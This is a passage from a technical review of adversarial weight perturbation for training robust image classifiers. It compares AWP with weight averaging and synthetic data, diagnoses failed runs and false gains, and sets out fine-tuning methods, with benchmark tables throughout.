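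Later work suggests that they matter little. Jin and colleagues' Wide ResNets also gained more than three points on CIFAR-10 when AWP was added to TRADES, and Kanai and colleagues' 2021 network gained 1.3 points with cross-entropy. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table also includes another team's method, Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training. With AWP, a Wide ResNet scores 31.20% under attack and 62.99% on unaltered images, compared with 29.33% and 60.64% for an entry with the same architecture but without AWP. The entry without AWP again used the 0.031 budget, so the match is not exact.

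### Why RST gained so little

RST probably gained little from AWP because its extra images already reduce the overfitting that AWP prevents. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used plain adversarial training, without AWP, to train a Wide ResNet ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with 500,000 extra images. Robust accuracy averaged 50.8% without the extra images and 58.4% with them.

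A single comparison cannot establish the pattern, though. The RST baseline is one released network, and Gowal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs with this kind of data. The AWP results had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points over five runs. The gain of 0.52 points therefore has a standard error of about 0.3, and the true effect could be anything from zero to about 1.1 points. RST also uses a 28-layer network, while plain TRADES uses 34 layers. A clean test would use the same method and network and vary only the number of images, with and without AWP.

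### Comparison with other regularisers

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also compared AWP with the regularisers that Rice and colleagues had tried, using the settings that had worked best. The network is the one in the running example, the attack is PGD-20, and the figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | L-infinity, best | L-infinity, last | Natural, L-infinity best | L2, best | L2, last |
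| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 52.8 | 44.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| L1 regularisation | 52.0 | 48.8 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| L2 regularisation | 51.6 | 47.4 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 63.6 |
| Cutout | 52.8 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| Mixup | 52.9 | 49.8 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
| AWP | 55.4 | 54.7 | 82.0 | 72.7 | 72.1 |

Under L-infinity, every method in the table slows the late decline in robust accuracy, but only AWP clearly raises the peak. Apart from AWP, only mixup beats plain training with early stopping (the best checkpoint in the first row), and only by 0.1 points. Mixup also lowers natural accuracy by nearly seven points, almost twice as much as AWP does. Under the L2 budget, mixup raises peak robust accuracy by about one point and AWP raises it by 3.5.

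Early stopping is easy to combine with AWP because it only requires saving the best checkpoint. The AWP runs already used the usual weight decay of 0.0005. The L2 row adds a much stronger penalty, which these results give no reason to use.

Wu and colleagues use softened labels, another partial remedy, which mix the true label with the predictions of an averaged copy of the network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without AWP, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.8% to 50.4% at the best checkpoint and from 43.2% to 47.2% at the last. Accuracy still fell 3.2 points after its peak, so softened labels do not replace AWP, but the two can be combined.

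### Weight averaging

Weight averaging competes more closely with AWP. During training, the program keeps a second set of weights that follows the first slowly:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

The finished network uses the averaged weights. With τ = 0.995, a common setting, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Averaging requires no extra gradients, so it adds even less computation than AWP.

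Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging consistently improved robustness. Without extra data, it helped as much as replacing cross-entropy with TRADES, which added 1.1 points in their runs. AWP adds a similar amount to cross-entropy on a Wide ResNet.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and weight averaging each appear to add about one percentage point of robust accuracy on top of the other, although the figures come from different research groups. With ordinary labels, a Wide ResNet from Wu and colleagues reached 55.0% under AutoAttack with both methods and about 54.0% with weight averaging alone. The original AWP network, without weight averaging, reached 54.0%.

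AWP should make weight averaging more effective, because it keeps the late weights good, and averaging weights that are all getting worse is of little use. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that weight averaging works better when there is less robust overfitting. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), weight averaging raised robust accuracy by up to 5.8 points when training also used mixup. Mixup alone has little effect on peak robust accuracy, so combining the two methods can help more than using either alone.

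Addepalli and colleagues combined TRADES, AWP, weight averaging and strong augmentation. RobustBench lists their 34-layer Wide ResNet at 57.8% robust and 88.7% natural accuracy, compared with 56.2% and 85.4% for TRADES with AWP on the same architecture. AWP is thus compatible with strong augmentation, but this comparison does not isolate AWP's contribution to the final score.

Weight averaging also makes the old AWP figures look less exceptional. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) still lists AWP's 56.17% as a baseline, alongside 55.19% for a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained with TRADES and weight averaging, but without AWP or extra data. The paper's own loss function raised the 55.19% to 55.79%.

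### Synthetic images remove the late fall

Since 2021, the largest gains have come from synthetic training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated these images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained the diffusion model only on CIFAR-10, so it used no outside photographs. Their recipe for adversarial training uses TRADES, weight averaging with τ = 0.995 and slightly softened labels, and lists no weight perturbation.

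The number of generated images varied while the training time stayed constant. Over 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, the network processes 20 million images, 30% original and 70% (14 million) generated. Each generated image therefore appears a number of times equal to 14 million divided by the size of the generated set.

| Generated images | Appearances of each | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
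| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 91 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

The first row shows that weight averaging does not prevent robust overfitting, since robust accuracy still fell nine points after its peak. With 500,000 or more generated images, this fall disappears. No generated image then appears often enough for the network to memorise it, and each original appears 120 times instead of 400. AWP's protection against the fall is therefore redundant.

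However, extra images may not be enough without weight averaging. In the semi-supervised runs of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy still ended well below its peak. Their network was smaller and their images were different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, but it suggests checking the learning curve even when the dataset is large.

AWP's effect on peak robust accuracy is harder to predict. In these experiments, robust accuracy on the training images falls as the number of generated images grows, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network lacks the capacity to use them all. Such a network would gain little from AWP, which makes training harder. Larger networks and longer training both help. With 20 million images and a larger batch, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%.

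Other regularisers had mixed effects when training used a million generated images. CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) and AutoAugment each lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 points, cutout left it unchanged, and mild label smoothing raised it by 0.5 points. A regulariser can therefore still help after the late fall in robust accuracy has disappeared, but it doesn't always.

### Where AWP stands now

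In April 2026, the five leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all used 50 million or 300 million synthetic images. AWP's original networks ranked 33rd with extra data (60.04% robust accuracy) and 56th without it (56.17%). The top entry, at 73.71%, came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues. The paper's listed settings again include no weight perturbation.

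Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a still higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. It reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. They trained it for 10,000 epochs with TRADES, weight averaging and softened labels, and kept the last checkpoint. That checkpoint would have been much less robust if training had ended with the kind of late fall in robust accuracy that AWP prevents.

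| Year | Work | Network | Extra images | AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | None | 56.2 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | None | 57.1 |
| 2020 | *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 500,000 real | 60.0 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | Real, unlabelled | 65.9 |
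| 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 1 million synthetic | 64.2 |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 50 million synthetic | 70.7 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 94 layers | 300 million synthetic | 73.7 |
| 2025 | Wu, Song and colleagues | Vision transformer | Synthetic | 75.0 |

The models in these comparisons differ in data, network size and training time, so the results do not show that AWP has become useless. Progress without extra images has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench that lists no extra images, real or synthetic, scores 58.1%, less than two points above AWP's 2020 result. The 70-layer network of Gowal and colleagues beat AWP by only one point with nearly six times as many weights.

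AWP's robust accuracy of 28.86% on CIFAR-100 ranks 30th on RobustBench, where the leading network has 42.66%. The best entry listed without extra images has 32.5%, so AWP is still close to the state of the art for someone who cannot obtain or generate more data.

Where a good generator is available, adding synthetic data should take priority. RobustBench lists the running example's architecture at 56.7% robust accuracy with a million synthetic images and 58.5% with 100 million. Jin and colleagues reported 51.7% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and AWP on CIFAR-10 alone. Image quality also matters. Wang and colleagues reported 57.8% with a million poor images made in only five generation steps, and 63.4% with images made in twenty.

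### Whether AWP would improve current recipes

The evidence on adding AWP to a recipe with millions of synthetic images and weight averaging is indirect and suggests a small effect. One reason comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who model the adversarial loss as the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a floor that depends on image quality. To fit this model, they generated enough images that, with few exceptions, the network saw each one only once. The network can then hardly memorise individual images, so AWP could help only by making it learn more from each new image.

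Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with scaling alone. In a small study, people also disagreed with the original label on about 10% of attacked images, because the attack had changed what the images seemed to show. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and architectures, because reaching that accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the training compute of their best network. One algorithmic gain comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which trains the classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model and reports consistent improvements beyond those from synthetic images alone.

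AWP is also worth its computing time only if it adds more robust accuracy than extra epochs would in the same time. With TRADES and ten PGD steps, the weight step adds about 17% to training time, which is enough for 17% more epochs. In the runs of Wang and colleagues with 20 million images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs added about two points. If the gain grows with the logarithm of training time, 17% more epochs would add about 0.4 points in a short run, just under the 0.5 points that AWP added on RST. Near the end of a long run, AWP would need to add much less, since going from 2,000 to 2,400 epochs added only 0.1 points.

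A fair test could use the 28-layer Wide ResNet with a million generated images and weight averaging. One group of networks would train with AWP for 400 epochs and the other without it for 467, which takes about the same computation. Because these training images are hard to fit, the sweep of γ should include values below 0.005. Five runs by Wang and colleagues in this setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so three runs per group should be enough to detect a difference of half a point.

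## Recognising failed runs and false gains

Such a comparison is valid only if every run is sound and the two groups differ only in AWP. Either problem may not be visible in ordinary training curves. A network can lose its robustness while its monitored accuracy stays high, and an overlooked setting can change robust accuracy more than AWP does.

### When PGD overstates robustness

Li and colleagues found in their 2024 study of TRADES that repeated runs with the same settings could produce very different results. They called a run unstable if its PGD accuracy on validation images was far above its AutoAttack accuracy on test images. Smaller batches, a lower β, a higher learning rate and more classes made instability more likely.

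They traced the problem to gradient masking. In an unstable network, the loss around each image is rugged, and PGD follows the local slope instead of the overall trend. Suppose that shifting a pixel value by u steps of 1/255 raises the loss by

$$0.1u + 0.05\sin(\pi u)$$

At the edge of the budget, u = 8, the rise is 0.8 and the ripple is a sixteenth as large. But the ripple is steeper than the trend, so the gradient points the wrong way at 28% of positions. If every pixel behaves like this, a single step from a random start moves 28% of them in the wrong direction and achieves only 44% of the increase available from the trend. More steps correct some of these errors and introduce others.

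The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures whether PGD has finished its job. For an L-infinity budget it is

$$c(x') = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g\rangle$$

where g is the gradient of the attack's loss at the altered image x'. The value is zero if every pixel with a nonzero gradient has already moved by the full ε in the direction of that gradient. A high value means that PGD stopped where the slope still offered a large gain. A low value is no guarantee, because it is also zero at a minor peak.

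AWP did not prevent the instability. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, all ten runs with AWP were unstable, compared with seven of ten without it. At β = 1, networks trained with AWP scored 28.8% under PGD-10 and 10.1% under AutoAttack. The difference between ten and seven could easily be chance, so AWP may not make instability worse. But it clearly does not reliably prevent it, since even a method that left 70% of runs unstable would produce ten unstable runs in a row less than 3% of the time. This makes sense because AWP computes its weight perturbation from the images PGD generates. If those images are weak, AWP flattens the loss on the wrong inputs.

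Li and colleagues noticed that some unstable runs recovered without help. They propose monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever it exceeds a threshold. They also suggest changing the settings that cause instability, or retraining.

The quickest check is to run AutoAttack on a thousand held-out images at the chosen checkpoint and compare the accuracy with that under PGD. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods under equal conditions. For most of them, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2 to 6 points below accuracy under 50-step PGD. A gap of more than about ten points needs an explanation.

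### When single-step training collapses

The second failure threatens anyone who shortens the training attack to save time. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces PGD's ten steps with a single step of full length:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x), y)\right)$$

A single-step attack finds a strong adversarial example only if the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Training can make the loss so curved that the single step lands on a harmless image while much more damaging ones lie nearby. The network then resists the training attack perfectly but has almost no robustness to PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which happens suddenly, unlike robust overfitting.

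Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and in a run with more frequent checkpoints, most of the fall happened within 75 batches. Meanwhile, natural accuracy rose, as did accuracy under a three-step attack, which reached 86%. Evaluating with a weak attack can therefore make a collapsed network appear highly robust.

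The running example trains with PGD-10, which makes this failure unlikely at its budget. A shorter attack is still tempting because it reduces training time. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10 reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training, while PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% after 117 minutes.

### Perturbing early layers more

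Ordinary AWP does not stop the collapse. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with single-step attacks, AWP and a budget of 16/255 ended with 88.5% natural accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The paper argues that the collapse starts in the early layers. Beforehand, random changes to their weights barely affect the loss. During the collapse, they are the first layers to become sensitive to such changes, and their largest singular values (the most each layer can stretch its input) nearly triple. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network cut its accuracy under the single-step attack by 22 points, which is good evidence that a few large weights provide the false defence. Accuracy under PGD rose only to 2.65%, so removing these weights restored little real robustness.

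The proposed method, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), therefore perturbs early layers most. In layer l of L, the perturbation is this fraction of the layer's weight norm:

$$\lambda_l = b\left[1 - \left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right]$$

In an 18-layer network, the first layer receives the full strength b, the second 35%, the fifth 17% and the seventeenth 1%. LAP finds the image and weight perturbations in the same backward pass, so it adds only about 7% to training time. It also leaves the weight perturbation in place after the update so that successive perturbations accumulate, which would be a programming error in ordinary AWP.

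Comparing variants at 16/255 shows what each change contributes:

| Variant | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWP, weights restored | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| AWP, perturbation left in the weights | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| LAP | 64.8 | 15.7 |
| LAP with random directions | 53.9 | 11.2 |

Leaving the perturbation in place is enough to prevent the collapse, but leaving it in place without favouring the early layers ruins natural accuracy. Even perturbations in random directions prevent the collapse, so keeping the perturbation in place seems to matter more than finding the worst direction.

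The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, without early stopping. Both single-step attacks start from a random point, and the second draws it from a wider range.

| Training attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single step, random start | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same with LAP | 43.1 | 26.0 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| Single step, wider random start | 44.2 | 30.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
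| The same with LAP | 45.0 | 30.6 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| PGD-10 | 46.4 | 33.1 | 22.0 | 10.9 |

LAP helps a lot where the baseline collapses, but adds at most one point elsewhere. It also needs tuning, since the published values of b for convolutional networks on CIFAR range from 0.001 to 0.48, depending on the attack and the budget.

LAP does not replace AWP's protection against robust overfitting. On the running example's 200-epoch schedule, the first LAP variant ended at 36.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD, though after 30 epochs it had reached 43.1% under AutoAttack, a harder test.

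### Weight drift

Pan's explanation for the collapse also concerns the weights. He kept an exponential average of them, w̄, alongside the current weights w, and measured the network along the line between the two:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w})$$

After the collapse, moving from the averaged weights w̄ to the weights w removed 69–77% of the robustness under PGD-10 but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Training therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

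This suggests why AWP fails here. AWP applies the weight change that raises the training loss most, and the harmful drift hardly changes that loss. A stronger perturbation of the same kind would still point in a different direction from the drift.

Pan handles collapse by resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs and was at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of collapsing runs. Pan applied the rule to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, but all four runs with resets avoided collapse and averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

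That record is limited evidence for the rule, because the rule triggered resets in only one of the four runs. Another seed collapsed without the rule and survived with it, but no reset took place, so the difference must be due to chance. Two runs with the same seed and identical training up to epoch 18 provide better evidence. The run with a threshold of 8 points finished at 50.6% accuracy. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and that run finished at 7.9%. The method also needs a robust average to return to. With plain FGSM training, the average drifts too, and training with resets reached only 38.3%.

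The eight parameter arrays that changed most in Pan's measurements are all in the last two of the network's four stages, and they account for 58% of the squared change. This is compatible with the emphasis on early layers if these arrays are the eight large convolutions in those stages, which hold about 92% of a ResNet-18's weights. The average squared change per weight would then be about nine times larger in the rest of the network. Pan also restored the 20% of arrays that had changed most, but this raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. A remedy confined to a few layers may therefore do little after a collapse, even if it can prevent one.

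### Backdoor-like behaviour

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training images and the network learns to respond to it. In this account, the single-step attack supplies the trigger. Its perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, and the network predicts the label from that pattern.

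In one test, penalising patterns shared by the perturbations within a class raised a ResNet-18's final AutoAttack accuracy from 0% to 14.8% at a budget of 16/255. The collapse to 0% therefore seems to depend on these patterns, although the penalty could also work by making the attack more varied.

Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and they designed a penalty aimed at these. With m as the mean absolute weight in a layer, each convolutional weight w adds approximately

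$$\exp\left(\frac{|w - m|}{m} - 10\right)|w - m|$$

to the loss. The exponential factor is 0.002 for a weight of 5m, 1 for a weight of 11m and 7.4 for a weight of 13m, so ordinary weights are almost free to move. All three runs with this penalty stayed stable. An L2 penalty on every weight did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the large weights worked only some of the time.

When models were trained with a randomly started single-step attack at 16/255, the outlier penalty and LAP both gave 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, but natural accuracy was 74.3% with the penalty and 64.8% with LAP. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that acting on the few harmful weights works better than disturbing whole layers. This also fits the earlier evidence that removing a few large weights disables the false defence.

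AWP is best used with a multi-step attack on the images where possible. If that takes too much computing time, the run needs a separate safeguard against collapse, and AWP can then be judged by what it adds to that safeguard.

### Gains that come from other settings

Even when no run fails, a gain attributed to AWP can come from something else. The easiest mistake is to compare final checkpoints. In the running example, AWP's gain is 10.3 points at the final checkpoints but 2.6 when both methods use their best checkpoints.

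Weight averaging can also produce a false gain when only one of the methods being compared uses it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%. Pan and Yao report in their abstract that good single-step methods match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods all use weight averaging, but under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 they match or surpass only the version of PGD training without it.

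Weight decay causes a subtler problem, because it hardly affects natural accuracy. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained 34-layer Wide ResNets with the two most common values and obtained these AutoAttack accuracies:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

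The choice of weight decay can reverse the ranking of TRADES and plain training or more than double the difference between them. TRADES leads by about two points if both methods use the same weight decay, trails by 1.3 points if only plain training uses the larger value, and leads by 5.1 points if only TRADES uses it.

The published gain of 3.1 points from adding AWP to TRADES was measured against a baseline that used the smaller weight decay. Pang and colleagues obtained 53.8% with the larger one, and AWP's 56.2% is about 2.3 points higher. This is only an estimate because the two results come from different programs, but most of the gain seems to remain.

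Pang and colleagues changed other settings one at a time. Every row uses a ResNet-18 except the first, which uses the Wide ResNet.

| Change | PGD-10 (points) | AutoAttack (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| SGD replaced by Adam | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| Batch size from 128 to 512, same learning rate | −2.9 | – |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Batch normalisation in test mode during the attack | +0.1 | +0.2 |
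| Learning-rate warm-up, 10 to 20 epochs | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Input-budget warm-up, 10 to 20 epochs | −0.3 to +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.0 |

The first three changes each shift PGD accuracy by more than the 2.6 points that AWP adds at the best checkpoint of the running example. The two kinds of warm-up make almost no difference, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap between two AWP set-ups. Preprocessing, which changed along with the delay in Kanai and colleagues' comparison, could explain such a gap.

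### Choosing on test images

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy inflates the result only slightly, by 0.2 points in the experiment of Rice and colleagues. Choosing hyperparameters this way can inflate it more. If ten values of γ are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the ten will look about 0.46 points better than average by chance. A comparison with a single baseline run would then count this difference as a gain from AWP.

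Like Rice and colleagues, Pan and Yao choose the checkpoint by PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. This rule depends on PGD being reliable. In one of Pan's runs, it selected a checkpoint with 43.2% PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Researchers can use PGD to choose a candidate, but they should confirm it with AutoAttack on held-out images before using the test set.

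### Weights that do not return

If the program fails to remove v, each batch leaves the weights slightly displaced towards higher loss. A distinctive symptom is growth in the weight norm of a layer followed directly by batch normalisation. The layer's perturbation is perpendicular to its weights, so with γ = 0.01 the norm grows by 0.005% per batch. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the decay exactly cancels this growth. After the first learning-rate cut, the decay is too weak to do so, and the norm grows by about 1.8% per epoch, reaching 2.4 times its pre-cut value by epoch 150.

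To test directly whether the code removes the weight perturbation v, one can set the learning rate to zero, run one batch and compare the weights before and after. They should match to within rounding error, which is negligible in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, about as much as AWP moves a typical weight, so adding and subtracting v can leave a different value. The program should keep its main copy of the weights in 32-bit precision. It can also avoid the subtraction by saving the weights before adding v and restoring them before the optimiser runs.

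### Diagnostic table

The table leaves out a badly chosen γ, which shows up in the balance between training and held-out accuracy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack accuracy more than ten points below PGD accuracy | Gradient masking, for example in an unstable TRADES run | FOSC during training, AutoAttack on held-out images | Larger batches, higher β, lower learning rate, input noise or a new run |
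| PGD accuracy collapses within an epoch while natural accuracy rises | Catastrophic overfitting | PGD with at least ten steps, then AutoAttack | More attack steps, LAP, outlier penalty or a reset to averaged weights |
| Weight norms climb after a learning-rate cut | Program does not remove v | One batch at zero learning rate | Restore weights from a saved copy |
| Large gain at the last checkpoint, small gain at the best | Baseline trained too long | Compare best checkpoints | Early stopping for both methods |
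| Gain disappears in another program | Other settings changed along with AWP | Set γ = 0 in the AWP script | Rerun the baseline with matching settings |
| Gain on test images but not on held-out ones | Selection on the test set | Count the settings tried | Choose on held-out images |
| Very large spread between seeds | One run failed | Inspect each run separately | Report the failure and find its cause |

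### The minimum report

An average can hide a failed run, even in a careful study. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method ELLE has a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If two of the runs scored about the same, they reached roughly 47% and the third roughly 3%. The same calculation for PGD-10 puts the third run at about 47%, so someone testing only with that attack would probably have missed the failure.

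A few successful seeds cannot rule out such failures either. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Excluding a rate above 10% with the same confidence would take 29 successful runs. Each network intended for use therefore needs its own AutoAttack test.

A reader can judge a claimed gain from AWP if the report contains at least the following:

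1. A baseline from the same program with γ = 0 and everything else unchanged, including weight decay, weight averaging, preprocessing and label smoothing.
2. The full training settings, together with γ, the layers perturbed, the number of weight steps and the epoch at which perturbation starts.
3. The images used to choose γ and the checkpoint, and the number of settings tried for each method.
4. Natural, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for both methods, at the best and last checkpoints.
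5. Results for at least three seeds, listed one by one, with failed runs included.
6. The training time of each method on the same hardware.

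## Fine-tuning pre-trained models with weight perturbation

Most of the runs described so far start from random weights. Many classifiers are instead made by fine-tuning, which takes a network already trained on a large dataset and adapts it to a new task. AWP can work there too. On CIFAR-10, it added 2.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy to a network pre-trained on other images. But fine-tuning can destroy what the network learned in pre-training, and there may be less robust overfitting for AWP to prevent.

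### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Fine-tuning usually takes fewer epochs and a much lower learning rate than training from scratch, so the weights can stay close to their starting values. *The Geometry of Robustness* measured how far the weights of CLIP models moved during fine-tuning on ImageNet, as a fraction of the norm of the starting weights. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 38%, an adversarial method called TeCoA by 47%, and the most conservative method by 8%. Methods that moved the weights further tended to lose more accuracy on tasks outside ImageNet (a correlation of −0.82). TeCoA's accuracy averaged 38.8% on eight other datasets, compared with 59.3% for CLIP before fine-tuning.

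An AWP perturbation with γ = 0.01 is therefore an eighth as long as the entire path of the most conservative method. The program removes it after each update, so it does no direct damage. But a bug that leaves it in place is more serious in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. If the perturbations pointed in unrelated directions, 100 batches would move the weights by about 10%, further than the most conservative method moves them in a whole run.

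### Whether a warm-up still makes sense

The main argument for delaying weight perturbation is that features mean little early in training, which mostly doesn't apply to pre-trained weights. A new output layer, however, starts with random weights. Every gradient that reaches the rest of the network passes through this layer, so the first weight perturbations partly reflect a random classifier. A delay of an epoch or so would avoid this. CLIP can skip the delay because it classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes and needs no new layer.

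The evidence for a gradual start is much stronger for attacks on the images. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six ordinary pre-trained networks on five small datasets for 50 epochs. With full-strength attacks (4/255) from the start, validation accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft types. Final accuracy tended to be worse when this delay was longer.

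Their remedy trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, then raises the input perturbation budget steadily until epoch 37 and holds it there. The table shows its effect on a Swin transformer trained to recognise aircraft types, with attacks at 4/255. The second network had already been adversarially pre-trained.

| Pre-training | Budget during fine-tuning | Natural accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
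| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 73.8 | 32.0 |
| Adversarial | Fixed | 74.0 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial | Scheduled | 77.2 | 49.9 |

Starting from a robust network helped more than the warm-up schedule did. With a robust starting network, the schedule raised natural accuracy but lowered robustness. Even with ordinary starting networks, the fixed budget gave higher accuracy under attack than the schedule in 9 of 30 combinations at 4/255.

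These results do not show that AWP needs a warm-up, because Ngnawé and colleagues did not perturb the weights. But their schedule makes the start epoch harder to choose. Waiting until the input budget reaches its final value is a sensible default in a long run, but here it would leave AWP only 13 of the 50 epochs. Starting at epoch 12, when the attacks begin, is also worth testing.

They also found negligible overfitting of accuracy under attack, so they reported results from the final epoch. In such a run, AWP can help only by raising the peak accuracy under attack, because there is no late decline to prevent.

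### Low-rank perturbation in a vision-language model

*The Geometry of Robustness* builds its own form of weight perturbation into a method called GRACE. The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pre-trained matrix W₀ and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The perturbation has the same form:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad W_{\text{perturbed}} = W_0 + BA + B'A'$$

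The correction has rank 64 and the perturbation a rank of at most 4. For each batch, GRACE does the following:

1. Compute the loss on clean images at the unmoved weights.
2. Run ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255.
3. Choose B′ and A′ to raise the loss on the attacked images, within a norm limit.
4. Add the loss on those images at the perturbed weights.
5. Add a penalty that grows as three feature vectors for an image spread apart: those for the clean image, the attacked image and the perturbed weights.
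6. Update A and B.

Every 1,000 batches, the program estimates each layer's curvature from squared gradients and uses it to set the rank of that layer's perturbation. The top 20% of layers get the highest rank, and the flattest get a low rank or zero. All ranks start at zero, so perturbation begins after a short delay. Only the middle and later blocks of the network received any perturbation, and the block with the highest rank also had the highest curvature when measured directly. The rank limits how many directions a perturbation can combine but not its length, since even a rank-1 perturbation can reach the norm limit.

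The table compares GRACE with other ways of fine-tuning the same CLIP model on ImageNet. PMG-AFT is adversarial fine-tuning guided by the original model. "Shifted" is the average over three ImageNet variants: newly collected photographs, sketches, and renditions such as paintings. "Other" is the average over eight other datasets. All values are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted, clean | Shifted, attacked | Other, clean | Other, attacked |
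| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
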